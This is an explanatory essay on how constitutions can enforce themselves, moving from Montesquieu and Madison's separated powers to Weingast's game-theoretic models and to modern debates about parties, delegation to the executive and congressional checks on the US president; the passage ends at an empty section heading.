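# Separated powers and self-enforcing constitutions, from Montesquieu and Madison to Weingast

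## What does it mean for a constitution to enforce itself?

A constitution is the set of rules that creates a government and limits what the people in it may do. Limits are needed because a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth, a dilemma that the political scientist Barry Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, considered fundamental to every market economy. Weakening the government does not help, since a government too weak to take people's property is probably also too weak to protect it from thieves. Citizens need a strong government that leaves their property alone even when it badly needs money.

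A constitution is self-enforcing when every party able to break its political rules prefers to obey them, given what it expects the others to do. Presidents, soldiers, judges, taxpayers and voters do the enforcing, not the document itself. The rules hold for as long as enough of these people find that obeying them, and making others obey, serves them better than the alternative.

### The missing enforcer

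Suppose a homeowner pays a builder half the price of a new roof in advance, and the builder keeps the money and never comes back. The homeowner sues, a court orders repayment, and if the builder still refuses, officers can seize his van. It makes no difference which of the two is richer or stronger, because the state is stronger than both.

Social contract theory treats government as an agreement among the governed. Hardin (2014), in *Social Yes; Contract No*, objected that a constitution lacks the third party, usually the state, that enforces a contract. If the state breaks the agreement, citizens have no higher office to appeal to. *Sovereignty as Exchange of Political Property Rights*, an article in *Public Choice*, defines a sovereign as a person or body that takes part in political bargains without any third party to enforce them.

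Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign who can make and repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him, and so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." The legal scholar Daryl Levinson, in *Parchment and Politics* (2011), finds this logic still compelling but not conclusive. He gives the example of a popular president who believes, along with most of the country, that a war is vitally necessary, but faces a constitutional limit on waging it. Presidents have sometimes broken the rules in such circumstances, and Levinson asks why they have not done so routinely.

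The usual explanation for why officials obey a constitution is that courts would stop them if they didn't. Levinson objects that this leaves open why officials obey courts. He borrows a question from another legal scholar, Matthew Stephenson, who asked why people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels. Judges command no troops, so if the president obeys a judge, someone other than the judge must be giving him a reason to.

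Any other guardian has the same problem, whether it is a senate, an army sworn to the constitution or a council of elders. James Madison, a principal designer of the United States Constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers", meaning limits on paper that nobody has the means and motive to defend, so he relied on the structure of government instead. But Levinson points out that Madison never explained why rules about structure would be harder to break than rules about rights. A majority that can ignore a bill of rights can presumably also ignore a second chamber. The chain of guardians must end with people who already have their own reasons to enforce the constitution.

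In *Constitutions and Commitment*, the economic historian Douglass North and Weingast (1989) argue that for a constitution to enforce itself, the major parties to the bargain must have an incentive to abide by it after they have made it. A king who needs a loan has good reason to promise repayment, but once he has the money, he needs another reason to keep that promise.

### Four terms from game theory

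Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Four of its terms make the definition of a self-enforcing constitution more precise.

An **equilibrium** is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Where everybody drives on the left, a driver who moves to the right meets oncoming traffic, so she stays on the left even when no police officer is watching. A self-enforcing constitution is an equilibrium: the ruler stays within the constitution's limits, the others obey the ruler but stand ready to resist a violation, and nobody can gain by changing course alone.

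Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, stress that the rule of law is a property of the whole pattern of institutions, beliefs and behavior that support one another, not of any single institution. They describe two decades of largely failed efforts to build the rule of law in poor countries and in countries leaving communism, a record that fits their view. Aid organizations tended to treat the job as introducing particular institutions, such as published laws and a working judiciary. A country can copy another's laws in a year, but doing so does not bring the expectations that lead people elsewhere to act on such laws.

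A **credible commitment** is a promise that others believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. For example, the only plumber in a village might promise to come back for free if his repair fails. His customers believe him without a written guarantee because the whole village would hear of a broken promise by evening, and he would lose far more than the hour he would have spent on the repair.

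A ruler who wants a loan next year has a reason to repay this year's. North and Weingast accept that reputation works this way but show its limits. Wars in early modern Europe were expensive and put the ruler's own survival at risk. A ruler who may not be on the throne next year cares little about next year's loans, so he is most tempted to default when his debts are largest. North and Weingast therefore distinguish rulers who only build a record of responsible behavior from rulers whose institutions prevent them from reneging, and they report that the first approach has very rarely succeeded. In their view, institutions supplement reputation by constraining the ruler when reputation is too weak to make him keep his word.

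In a **coordination game**, each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose, and there is more than one possible equilibrium. Two friends are talking on the phone when the line drops. If both redial, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. Having the original caller redial while the other waits works as well as the reverse, provided both friends expect the same arrangement.

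Citizens under a ruler who breaks the rules face a similar problem with much more at stake. A person who protests alone may well go to prison, but one who protests among a million others probably will not. Everybody protesting can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can everybody staying home. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modeled the policing of rights as this sort of coordination problem. Unlike the friends on the phone, the citizens in his model differ in their circumstances, which makes it hard for them to settle on a common response by themselves.

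A **focal point** is a publicly known rule or event that leads people to expect the same response from one another. A traffic light is an example. The choice of green for "go" is arbitrary, but two drivers approaching a crossing from different streets both know what the lights mean, and each knows that the other knows. A commentary from the think tank AIER compares this to constitutions, which specify the branch of government responsible for each activity and so supply "rules of the road" for officials and the public. Hadfield and Weingast describe a body of theory in which law in general works this way. A legal institution announces one of several equilibria, and people follow it because they expect others to. In their own model, the announcement works only if the rules are stable, open, universal and clear. That seems right, because nobody can predict a neighbor's response from a rule that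 is secret or changes every month.

Several theorists understand a constitution primarily as a way to coordinate people rather than as a social contract. Ordeshook, in *Constitutional stability*, credits Hardin with this idea and with the point that it helps explain how constitutions come to enforce themselves. Hardin's argument draws on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Most citizens never agreed to their constitution and do not believe their obligations depend on having done so. They acquiesce because moving to different rules would require a great many people to move at once. Hardin also argues that a settled convention more or less automatically leaves anyone who goes against it worse off, without others having to act against them.

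Levinson's work suggests that the presidency itself, and not only the limits on it, depends on shared expectations. There is a president to restrain only because people widely agree on who holds the office and what authority it carries. A ruler's power consists largely of other people's obedience, and many of them obey because they expect others to.

Still, the traffic light is a misleading model in one respect. Every driver wants the rule to hold because nobody wants a crash, but a ruler who could take the treasury may badly want to break the rule. The automatic consequences Hardin describes will deter an official who ignores the established procedures and finds that no other office will process his papers. They are less likely to deter a head of government who has the army's loyalty, and somebody may have to act against him. Coordination explains how citizens could act together, but whether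 that prospect restrains the ruler depends on what he stands to gain and lose.

### When obedience pays

A simple inequality shows the weighing. It is this text's own illustration, and far cruder than the published models.

A ruler is considering a violation, such as seizing bank deposits or cancelling an election. If the violation succeeds, the ruler gains G. If others defeat it, the ruler loses L, which may include office, fortune and liberty. The ruler expects defeat with probability p, and therefore success with probability 1 − p. Obeying changes nothing, so it counts as zero. The violation is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and the ruler obeys when that amount is zero or less:

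pL ≥ (1 − p)G

Solving for p gives a threshold of G / (G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 10/40 = 0.25. At p = 0.2 the violation is worth 8 − 6 = 2, and the ruler goes ahead. At p = 0.3 it is worth 7 − 9 = −2, and the ruler holds back. A ruler who thinks defeat unlikely may therefore still be deterred, since any chance of defeat above one in four is enough when the loss from defeat is three times the gain from success.

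If L rises to 90, the threshold falls to 0.1. If L falls to 10, the threshold rises to 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to North and Weingast's wartime default. Suppose L is revenue that the ruler would forgo next year, and the ruler has a discount factor of 0.5. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period compared with the present one. The ruler then counts the loss of 30 as only 15, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.4. A chance of defeat that deterred the ruler in peacetime may not be enough during a war.

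Unlike G and L, the probability p is an expectation about other people. If citizens and officials all expect one another to resist, p is high and the ruler obeys, so nobody has to resist. If they all expect one another to stay at home, p is low and the ruler violates the limits, even though the constitution's wording is the same. Rulers can also misjudge p. One who puts it at 0.1 when the true figure is 0.6 will attempt the violation and probably lose. The inequality also leaves out many other factors, including a ruler's taste for risk and the chance to try again later.

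The main accounts of self-enforcement explain different parts of it. Montesquieu and Madison both divide power among separate bodies, and Madison's design gives officials the means and motives to resist one another, which raises p from inside the government. Weingast's 1997 game also concerns p, but it deals with resistance from outside the government and explains whether citizens resist a violation together or leave its victims to resist alone. North and Weingast deal more with L. In their account of England after the revolution of 1688, the removal of one king made later kings take the threat of removal seriously. These accounts complement each other more than they compete, because L is multiplied by p, so even a large loss does not deter a ruler who is sure of avoiding it.

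### Self-enforcing does not mean just or unbreakable

The definition covers only the parties able to break the rules, so a constitution can be self-enforcing even if it treats everyone else very badly.

The early United States is the standard case. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on the issue of slavery. The "balance rule", the practice of keeping slave states and free states equal in number, helped keep that issue under control by giving the South a veto over national policy. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* describes the rule as a credible commitment that the national government would not harm slavery. Northern attacks on slavery could not get past the veto, and since they were costly and achieved little, most Northerners did not attempt them. The commitment worked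 for decades, securing the enslavement of millions of people who had no part in the bargain. Even the self-enforcing democracy that reemerged after the Civil War was, as *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* adds in parentheses, "for white males".

The gap between whether a constitution lasts and whether it is fair also appears, in a milder form, in current arguments about rules that constrain majorities. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, note that advocates of strong democracy have long criticized such rules as anti-democratic. Showing that a rule helps a constitution last does not answer these critics, because their complaint is about fairness.

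A self-enforcing constitution can still break down. The balance rule survived sectional crises that ended in compromises in 1820 and 1850, but an attempt at another compromise failed in 1861. Most democratic constitutions fail much sooner. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) gives an estimated half-life of sixteen years for those adopted between 1789 and 2005. An equilibrium lasts only while the gains, losses and expectations behind it stay within certain bounds. If G rises from 10 to 90 while L stays at 30, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and a ruler once deterred by a 30 percent chance of defeat will now go ahead.

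## How did Montesquieu and Madison expect power to check power?

The French judge Charles-Louis de Secondat, Baron de Montesquieu, spent twenty years on a comparative study of government, which he published in 1748 as *The Spirit of the Laws*. Most of the book is about how laws vary with climate, trade, religion and custom, but two chapters of its eleventh part, book XI, became the standard text on separated powers.

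In chapter 4, Montesquieu says that anyone with power tends to abuse it and will carry it as far as it will go. Since he did not expect better officials, he wanted a government arranged so that "power should be a check to power."

Montesquieu wanted power to check power in order to protect liberty, by which he meant a kind of security. In chapter 6 he describes liberty as the peace of mind that comes from each person's belief in his own safety, and he thinks a government provides it when no citizen needs to fear another. By this standard, a man who is never arrested may still be unfree if he lives in fear because an official could arrest him on a whim.

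Chapter 6 distinguishes three powers: making laws, carrying out public decisions, and judging crimes and disputes. Montesquieu held that joining any two destroys liberty, and gave a reason for each pair. A monarch or senate that both makes and executes the laws can write tyrannical laws in order to enforce them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the law has arbitrary control over people's lives, since he can decide after the fact what counts as an offense. A judge who also holds executive power can act like an oppressor.

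A town council that writes the parking rules, issues the fines and hears the appeals can ban parking on one street the week after a critic moves there, fine her, and reject her appeal. If an independent judge hears the appeal, the council can still write the spiteful rule, but it needs the judge to uphold the fine.

### Enacting, rejecting and paying the army

Montesquieu also gave the separate bodies some control over one another. His legislature has two chambers, one for the nobility and one for the people's representatives, and each can reject what the other proposes. The monarch holds the executive power and can veto the legislature's bills.

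Montesquieu distinguished this power to reject, or veto, from the power to enact, which means giving orders on one's own authority or correcting the orders of others. The monarch needs a veto because the legislature would otherwise gradually take over his authority. If he could also enact laws, he would both make and execute them, which is one of the combinations that Montesquieu considers fatal to liberty in chapter 6.

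The legislature can examine how the executive has carried out its laws. It may not try the monarch, since that would make him its servant, but it can punish the ministers who gave him bad advice. The lower house accuses them and the upper house judges them.

The legislature also controls the money. Montesquieu warned that it would no longer be able to check the executive if it granted taxes permanently instead of year by year, or if it permanently granted command over fleets and armies. He thought that an army, once raised, should take its orders from the executive because its work is action rather than debate. He therefore wanted soldiers who came from the people and shared their outlook, or else a standing army that lived among the people and that the legislature could disband at will.

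The annual grant of taxes comes closer to enforcing itself than anything else in the chapter. Montesquieu let the monarch decide when the legislature meets, and a monarch might prefer never to call it. But once last year's taxes expire, he has to call it or stop paying his soldiers. This works only while the soldiers refuse to collect the taxes for him.

Judges play no part in these checks. Montesquieu called their power "in some measure next to nothing" and wanted temporary panels of ordinary citizens to decide cases by the letter of the law. He also recognized that bodies able to block one another might do nothing. He answered that events would force them to act, and to act together. This is the weakest step in the chapter's argument, since events can force a government to act without making its parts agree on what to do.

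Montesquieu presented all this as the constitution of England, but the England of chapter 6 is idealized. The chapter is better read as a design, with reasons for it, than as a report of how a free country worked. The constitutional historian M.J.C. Vile (1998), in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, points out that England had professional judges, as Montesquieu acknowledged elsewhere in *The Spirit of the Laws*. Montesquieu wrote that it was not his business to examine whether the English actually enjoyed this liberty, only to observe that their laws established it. He also predicted that liberty would end if a committee drawn from the legislature replaced the monarch as the executive. Britain later adopted cabinet government, which is very close to what he described, and British liberty did not end.

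### Separated functions and social orders

Montesquieu's idea is easy to confuse with an older tradition of balancing power against power. The Greek historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, believed that every simple form of government decays: monarchy into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule. He thought Rome had escaped this decay by combining the three, with consuls who acted like monarchs, an aristocratic Senate and popular assemblies. Theorists call this **mixed government**. It gives each social order (the one, the few and the many) its own institution.

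The **separation of powers** assigns lawmaking, execution and judging to different bodies, whatever class their members come from. Rome did not divide its government this way, since its popular assemblies tried capital cases as well as voting on war and peace. **Checks and balances** are the partial powers, such as a veto, that let one body block or punish another. A country could have separation without checks if each body did its own job and could not interfere with the others.

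Montesquieu used all three ideas but did not always distinguish them. Vile notes that a sentence in chapter 6 about "these three powers" seems to mean the king, the lords and the commons rather than the legislature, executive and judiciary. But Montesquieu also moved away from mixed government. English writers treated the king as part of Parliament, while Montesquieu placed the king outside the legislature, as a separate executive with a veto.

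Mixed government has an advantage over separation alone because its members already have a motive to defend their institutions. Nobles will defend a chamber of nobles because it protects their rank and property. The United States had no hereditary nobility. *Montesquieu's Day in Court* (2026), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, observes that the U.S. Constitution also has no formal mechanism for representing classes. Madison therefore had to give officials some other reason to defend their institutions.

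### Partial mixing in Federalist 47

Madison addressed this problem in numbers 47 to 51 of *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. Hamilton also claimed to have written some of these five, but most scholars credit Madison.

Opponents of the Constitution had accused it of violating Montesquieu's rule by mixing the three powers. The president could veto bills, and the Senate shared in appointments and tried impeachments. In *The Federalist 47*, Madison agreed that putting all three powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny," but denied that partial mixing had this effect. He cited Montesquieu's own model, the British constitution. The king made treaties that had the force of law and appointed the judges, and the House of Lords was both a legislative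 chamber and the highest court of appeal. Since Montesquieu admired this constitution, Madison reasoned, he could not have meant that the branches should have no control over one another. Madison concluded that the rule forbids only giving the whole power of one department to those who hold the whole power of another.

He then went through the state constitutions and found none that kept the departments completely apart. Maryland's, for example, declared that the three powers ought to be forever separate, yet it had the legislature choose the governor and the governor appoint the judges.

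Madison was right that Montesquieu allowed some mixing, since the veto and impeachment are both in chapter 6. But Madison's version of the rule is very permissive. A president who could make nine tenths of the country's laws by decree would pass, because he would not hold the *whole* legislative power. Vile reads Montesquieu as also making the stricter demand that each body keep mainly to its own function. Lawyers still argue over this. *Montesquieu's Day in Court* criticizes US Supreme Court opinions that cite Montesquieu to support rigid boundaries, and argues that his real question was whether an arrangement leaves power effectively checked. Madison took up that question next.

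### Why written boundaries failed

Madison had already shown that the departments may overlap. In *The Federalist 48*, he argued that they must, because nobody can keep them separate in practice unless each has some constitutional control over the others. Most of the state constitutions had relied on precise descriptions of the boundaries, which he dismissed as "parchment barriers", and he cited two states as evidence that this method had failed.

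Virginia's constitution declared the three departments separate, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that all their powers had ended up with the legislature. Governors and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some also depended on it to stay in office, so they were unlikely to resist it. If they did, the legislature could enact its decision as a law that bound them. Jefferson added that 173 despots, roughly the number of legislators, would be as oppressive as one.

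Pennsylvania had gone further and created a council of censors to investigate whether the branches had kept to the constitution. The council met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, as the constitution required. It also found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts.

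Neither source was neutral. Jefferson was a former governor complaining about a legislature. Party conflict divided the Pennsylvania council, but Madison pointed out that both sides accepted most of the facts. Two states are a small sample, but if clear wording were enough to make a constitution enforce itself, neither state's constitution should have failed so quickly.

Madison also explained why the legislature was the branch most likely to encroach on the others, although Americans, who had recently fought a king, were still watching for executive tyranny. In a republic where the executive has limited power and a short term, the legislature has the broadest powers and the vaguest limits, so it can easily disguise its encroachments. It also controls the salaries of officials in the other branches.

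In *The Federalist 49*, Madison opposed Jefferson's proposal to let the public settle disputes between the branches. Jefferson had drafted a constitution under which two of the three branches, by a two-thirds vote of each, could call a convention to correct violations of it. Madison replied that this would be useless if two branches combined against the third. If the executive or the judges appealed against the legislature, he thought they would probably lose, because legislators were numerous and had friends and relations all over the state. Many legislators would also win seats in the convention and so judge their own conduct.

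Madison also worried that frequent appeals to the people would wear away the respect a constitution gains with age, because each appeal suggests that the constitution is defective. He thought all governments rest on opinion, and that people hold an opinion more firmly and act on it more readily when they believe many others share it. This is close to the modern idea of a constitution as a means of coordination, since citizens have less reason to expect their neighbors to defend the rules if the country reopens them every few years.

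Scheduled reviews seemed no better to Madison. In *The Federalist 50*, he pointed out that if the review comes soon after the violation, the same people and passions are still at work. If it comes ten years later, the prospect is too distant to restrain a legislature that badly wants something now. In terms of the ruler's calculation, the legislature heavily discounts the distant penalty, which shrinks its expected loss. Madison again used Pennsylvania's censors as his example. Some had held office during the period they were reviewing, and the council split into two fixed parties that voted against each other on nearly everything. As far as Madison knew, its rulings on the constitution had no effect on the legislature's practice.

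### Means and motives

If neither clear wording nor appeals to the public would keep the departments within their limits, the officials themselves would have to do it. Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, proposed giving the people who run each department "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment by the others. The means are legal powers, such as a veto, and Madison expected officeholders' own ambition to give them a motive to use those powers. A president who enjoys being powerful will object when Congress takes away part of the presidency's power, even if he isn't public-spirited.

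For power to check power, each department needs what Madison called "a will of its own." Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other departments, and they should not depend on those departments for their pay. Madison made an exception for judges. Another branch may choose them because they need special qualifications, and since they hold office permanently, they soon stop feeling dependent on whoever chose them.

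Madison did not treat the departments equally, because they are not naturally equal. The legislature predominates in a republic, so he wanted to weaken it by dividing it into two chambers elected in different ways. The executive was weaker and needed strengthening. He considered an absolute veto its natural defense, but feared that a president would be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested instead a link between the president and the Senate, the weaker chamber, so that senators would have some reason to support the president's rights without abandoning those of the legislature.

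A simple calculation, which Madison did not use, shows why separate wills matter so much to the design. Suppose a violation must get past three bodies, each of which would block it with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the violation gets past all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance of defeat is about 0.66. If one group controls all three and they always decide alike, the chance of defeat is only 0.3. A ruler who would lose as much from defeat as he would gain from success holds back only if the chance of defeat is at least 0.5. Three independent bodies would therefore deter him, but three bodies controlled by one group would not, even with the same legal powers.

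### One bill through the system

A bill might create an agency to regulate elections and let the leaders of Congress choose most of the people who run it. Under the Constitution, the president appoints such officials with the Senate's consent, so the bill would take a power that belongs largely to the president.

The bill has to pass both chambers in the same form, so either can stop it. Members of the House of Representatives have little motive to do so, since their leaders gain jobs to hand out. Senators gain too, but they would have to share with the House a role in appointments that the Constitution gives to the Senate alone. Senators also answer to different people than House members do. State legislatures originally chose senators, and the voters of a whole state have elected them since 1913. Senators serve six-year terms, while House members face the voters of a single district every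 two years.

If both chambers pass the bill, it goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or return it with objections. The president has the clearest motive to resist, because the bill would reduce the president's power. Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member votes, that takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. The link Madison hoped for between the president and the Senate therefore needs to influence only about a third of the senators.

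If Congress overrides the veto, anyone the new agency fines can sue and argue that its members hold office illegally. Judges can refuse to apply a law that they find unconstitutional. This power, known as judicial review, goes far beyond what Montesquieu gave his panels of citizens. The Constitution does not mention it explicitly, but Hamilton defended it in *Federalist 78* and the Supreme Court claimed it in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803).

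It is harder to explain why judges would resist Congress than why the president would. Permanent tenure and a salary that Congress cannot cut remove one reason for judges to give in, but they still need a motive to resist. They may care about the authority of their court, their professional reputation or the law itself. They also need other people to obey the ruling. Here the president will gladly obey, since the ruling gives the appointments back, but judges who rule against the president have no such natural ally.

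Congress passed a law much like this one in 1974, when it let its leaders choose four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission. President Gerald Ford had the means to resist and an apparent motive, but he signed the law. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Officials have motives besides the power of their office, including loyalty to a party with members in every branch.

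### Who is to blame?

The Constitution's opponents, known as Anti-Federalists, also objected that its structure was too complicated. Samuel Bryan, writing in Philadelphia as "Centinel", argued in October 1787 that a simple government is the most accountable. He thought that most people do not follow politics closely and that, under a complicated structure, they would disagree about who caused an abuse, with some blaming the Senate and others the House. He also doubted that the clashing ambitions of officials would produce the public good.

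This is a serious objection to a self-enforcing constitution, because voters cannot punish a violation if they cannot identify the violator. Madison called dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government and described his internal checks as "auxiliary precautions". Internal checks that confuse voters therefore weaken the control he considered primary.

Madison replied that a simple constitution, which keeps the powers apart but gives no branch a way to defend itself, would soon look like Virginia's, with one body in charge of everything. He did care about clear responsibility within a branch. In *The Federalist 48* he blamed some of the Pennsylvania executive's misconduct on its being a council, whose members could hide behind one another. The federal Constitution has a single president. It also requires the president to put objections to a bill in writing, and Congress to record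 by name how each member votes on an override.

These rules make a veto fight fairly easy to follow. They help less when a bill quietly dies in one chamber, or when Congress writes a vague law and the president carries it out badly. I think Bryan was probably right that checks reduce clarity to some extent.

 Madison's case is that the alternative costs more, and the experience of Virginia and Pennsylvania gives him some support.

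### States and a multiplicity of interests

The safeguards described so far protect the departments of a single government from each other. Madison ended *The Federalist 51* with two more. The first is federalism, which divides power between a national government and the states. Each level has its own separate departments and can resist the other, and Madison called this arrangement "a double security" for the people's rights.

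Madison also saw a danger that separated powers might not stop. If most citizens share an interest in oppressing the rest, they can elect a House, a Senate and a president who agree with them, and no branch will have a motive to object. One solution is a ruler who does not depend on the majority, such as a hereditary king. He rejected this because such a ruler might side with the majority anyway, or turn against everybody.

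Madison preferred a society with so many different interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. He compared this to religion. A sect that includes 60 percent of the people can outlaw the others by itself, but if there are ten sects of equal size, at least six must agree on whom to persecute, and each of the six has to wonder whether it will be next. Madison expected a large republic to contain more such groups than a small one. He thought that Rhode Island, left on its own, would suffer so much majority oppression that the factions responsible would soon ask for a ruler independent of the people.

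The argument depends on interests that cut across one another. It is weaker where a single division, such as the one over slavery, separates whole regions, and it gives no reason to expect protection for people whom every faction excludes from the vote.

A large republic also makes it harder for the public to defend itself. In *Federalist 10*, Madison counted it an advantage of size that people with a common unjust aim would struggle to discover their strength and act together. People with a just complaint against their rulers face the same difficulty. They can organize more easily through state governments, which already have officials, money and public attention. In *Federalist 46*, Madison expected the state militias to outnumber any army the national government could raise.

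## Do officeholders defend the powers of their own branch?

Madison expected ambition to lead officials to defend the powers of their office. If he was right, members of Congress should object when a president takes over a decision that belongs to Congress, even when they agree with the decision.

Officeholders often don't defend their branch's powers. Levinson imagines a hawkish senator who wants a global war on terrorism. The easiest way for her to get one is to give the president open-ended authority to wage it. Congress loses power, but she gets the policy she wanted and her voters are pleased. Levinson argues that officials in a democracy gain power by getting things done, so a senator who can get more done through the president has no obvious reason to guard the Senate's powers.

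The size of Congress further weakens a member's motive to defend its powers. A senator has one vote in a hundred, so she gains little personally when Congress gains power, while a president personally enjoys much of any power the presidency gains. Levinson accepts that presidents therefore behave somewhat as Madison expected, though he puts more weight on public pressure. Voters hold the president responsible for the government's successes and failures, so presidents act aggressively even on problems they can do little about.

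### Why Congress gives power away

The growth of federal agencies during and after the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's program of the 1930s, was probably the largest shift of power from Congress to the executive since the founding. Congress made the shift itself by passing laws that told agencies to write the detailed rules. Levinson argues that it did so because voters wanted more regulation than Congress had time to write, and because much of it required expertise that legislators lacked. Levinson adds that delegation helped members win re-election, because they could take credit for a regulation's benefits and blame the agency for its costs.

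War powers followed a similar course after 1945. Most voters pay little attention to foreign affairs, so it is safest for a member of Congress to let the president lead and criticize him later if things go badly. Ronald Reagan used force in Grenada and Libya without following the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law meant to give Congress a say in such decisions. Members who supported the operations kept quiet about his failure to follow the law.

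State officials have mixed motives too. Madison counted on them to resist the national government, but farm states elect representatives who lobby for federal farm subsidies, and officials in states with military bases want more federal defense spending. State officials have no reason to use their power to resist the national government when they want it to do more.

Levinson calls part of his evidence "casual empiricism", and these are examples rather than a systematic count. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a Congress that guards its power, since it could have refused to pass any of the laws that delegated that power.

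### Parties in place of branches

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes offered an explanation of when the branches do compete. They disputed the belief that the separation of powers produces checks and balances by itself, an idea that junior high school students can recite, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

Political parties, which the Constitution's designers neither planned for nor wanted, give officials of the same party a common interest, even when they serve in different branches. Members of the president's party gain when the president succeeds, because voters judge the party as a whole and a popular president helps its candidates, while members of the other party gain when the president fails. Levinson and Pildes concluded that competition between the branches depends on which party controls each one. The branches may compete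 much as Madison hoped under divided government, when different parties hold the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress, but competition may disappear under unified government even though every legal power remains in place.

They also proposed giving the minority party more power to investigate the executive under unified government, because that party has the motive to investigate but lacks the means. Germany has a rule of this kind, which lets a quarter of the members of its lower house require an investigative committee.

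Several famous confrontations fit the argument. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying, and the Iran-Contra hearings, all of which took place when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. Impeachments follow the same pattern, since the president's opponents controlled the House when it impeached Andrew Johnson, Bill Clinton and, both times, Donald Trump.

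New America goes too far, though, in saying that the separation of powers has no force without divided government. In 1937 Roosevelt's own party had a very large Senate majority, and the Senate blocked his plan to add justices to the Supreme Court. In 1966 the Democratic senator J. William Fulbright held televised hearings on a Democratic president's war in Vietnam. The political scientist David Mayhew, in *Divided We Govern* (1991), found that Congress had held high-profile investigations about as often under unified as under divided government since 1946. In 2008, however, Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz published research that found more investigations under divided government. The findings may differ partly because the parties were looser coalitions in the period Mayhew studied. Fulbright, a southern Democrat, had much less to fear from his party than a senator facing a primary today.

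### When two bodies are better than one

The economists Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini reached a related conclusion in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). They modeled politicians who want to divert public money to themselves and voters who can punish them only by voting them out. In the model, dividing power between two bodies helps voters if the bodies' interests conflict and both must agree before anything happens. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why.

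Suppose the treasury collects 100 a year and politicians have a discount factor of 0.8. An income of r every year is then worth r + 0.8r + 0.64r and so on, or 5r. A single ruler can take all 100 this year and lose the next election. To prevent this, voters have to let him keep enough each year he stays in office that the steady income is worth at least 100 to him, which means at least 20 a year.

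Next, suppose two bodies can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent. Voters allow each body r and vote both out if more than 2r goes missing. Either body could grab everything the other leaves, which is 100 − r. It holds back only if 5r is at least 100 − r, so r must be at least 16.7. Together the two bodies cost voters 33.3 a year, more than the single ruler, because each could take most of the same treasury and voters have to pay both not to.

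Now suppose the executive proposes how much to spend in total, the legislature proposes how to divide it, and each proposal needs the other body's approval. If the executive added 20 for the politicians to share, the legislature could allocate the extra 20 to itself once the total was fixed. The executive would lose the next election and gain nothing, so it keeps the total down. The legislature wants the extra money but cannot raise the total alone. Voters can therefore limit the two bodies to taking less than the 20 they had to let a single ruler take.

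The arrangement fails if the executive and the legislature can agree in advance to share the extra money and trust each other to keep the deal. They then act like one ruler, and voters again allow 20. The model has no political parties, but a party makes such a deal easier because its members work together for years and need one another's help to win elections. The model gives a precise version of what Levinson and Pildes feared about unified government.

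### Rivals inside the president's party

A party is rarely as united as a single ruler. In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, Elinson (2023) argues that scholars who shifted their focus from rivalry between branches to rivalry between parties overlooked conflict within parties. He treats partisanship as a product of rules and procedures rather than a fixed trait of officeholders. How a party selects candidates and raises money affects whether its members can safely break with it.

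In an earlier abstract of *The Merits of Faction*, Elinson observes that disagreement within the president's party often stops Congress from passing the president's program even under unified government. In 2017, for example, Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, and had promised for years to repeal Barack Obama's health insurance law, but three Republican senators joined the Democrats and the Senate rejected the repeal by 51 votes to 49.

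Elinson argues that a divided majority is also likely to struggle to limit the president. He notes that divided government has not produced a sustained defense of Congress's powers, although Levinson and Pildes give reasons to expect one.

Both observations make sense given Montesquieu's distinction between rejecting and enacting. A few dissenters in the president's party can stop a bill by voting no. But to stop something the president is already doing under an old law, Congress usually has to pass a new one, which the president can veto. A few dissenters are then far too few, because an override takes two thirds of each chamber. So when Congress delegates power broadly, later Congresses usually need more votes to resist how the president uses it.

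The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers of Congress end a presidential emergency by majority vote, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot make legally binding decisions this way, and in 1985 Congress amended the act to require a resolution that the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can now keep an emergency in force with the support of only 34 senators.

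Committees give dissenters somewhat better means of checking a president, because a committee chair can hold hearings, demand documents and delay a nominee without a two-thirds vote. But the majority party chooses the chairs, so a president with a disciplined party has less to fear from them.

### Do elections do the work instead?

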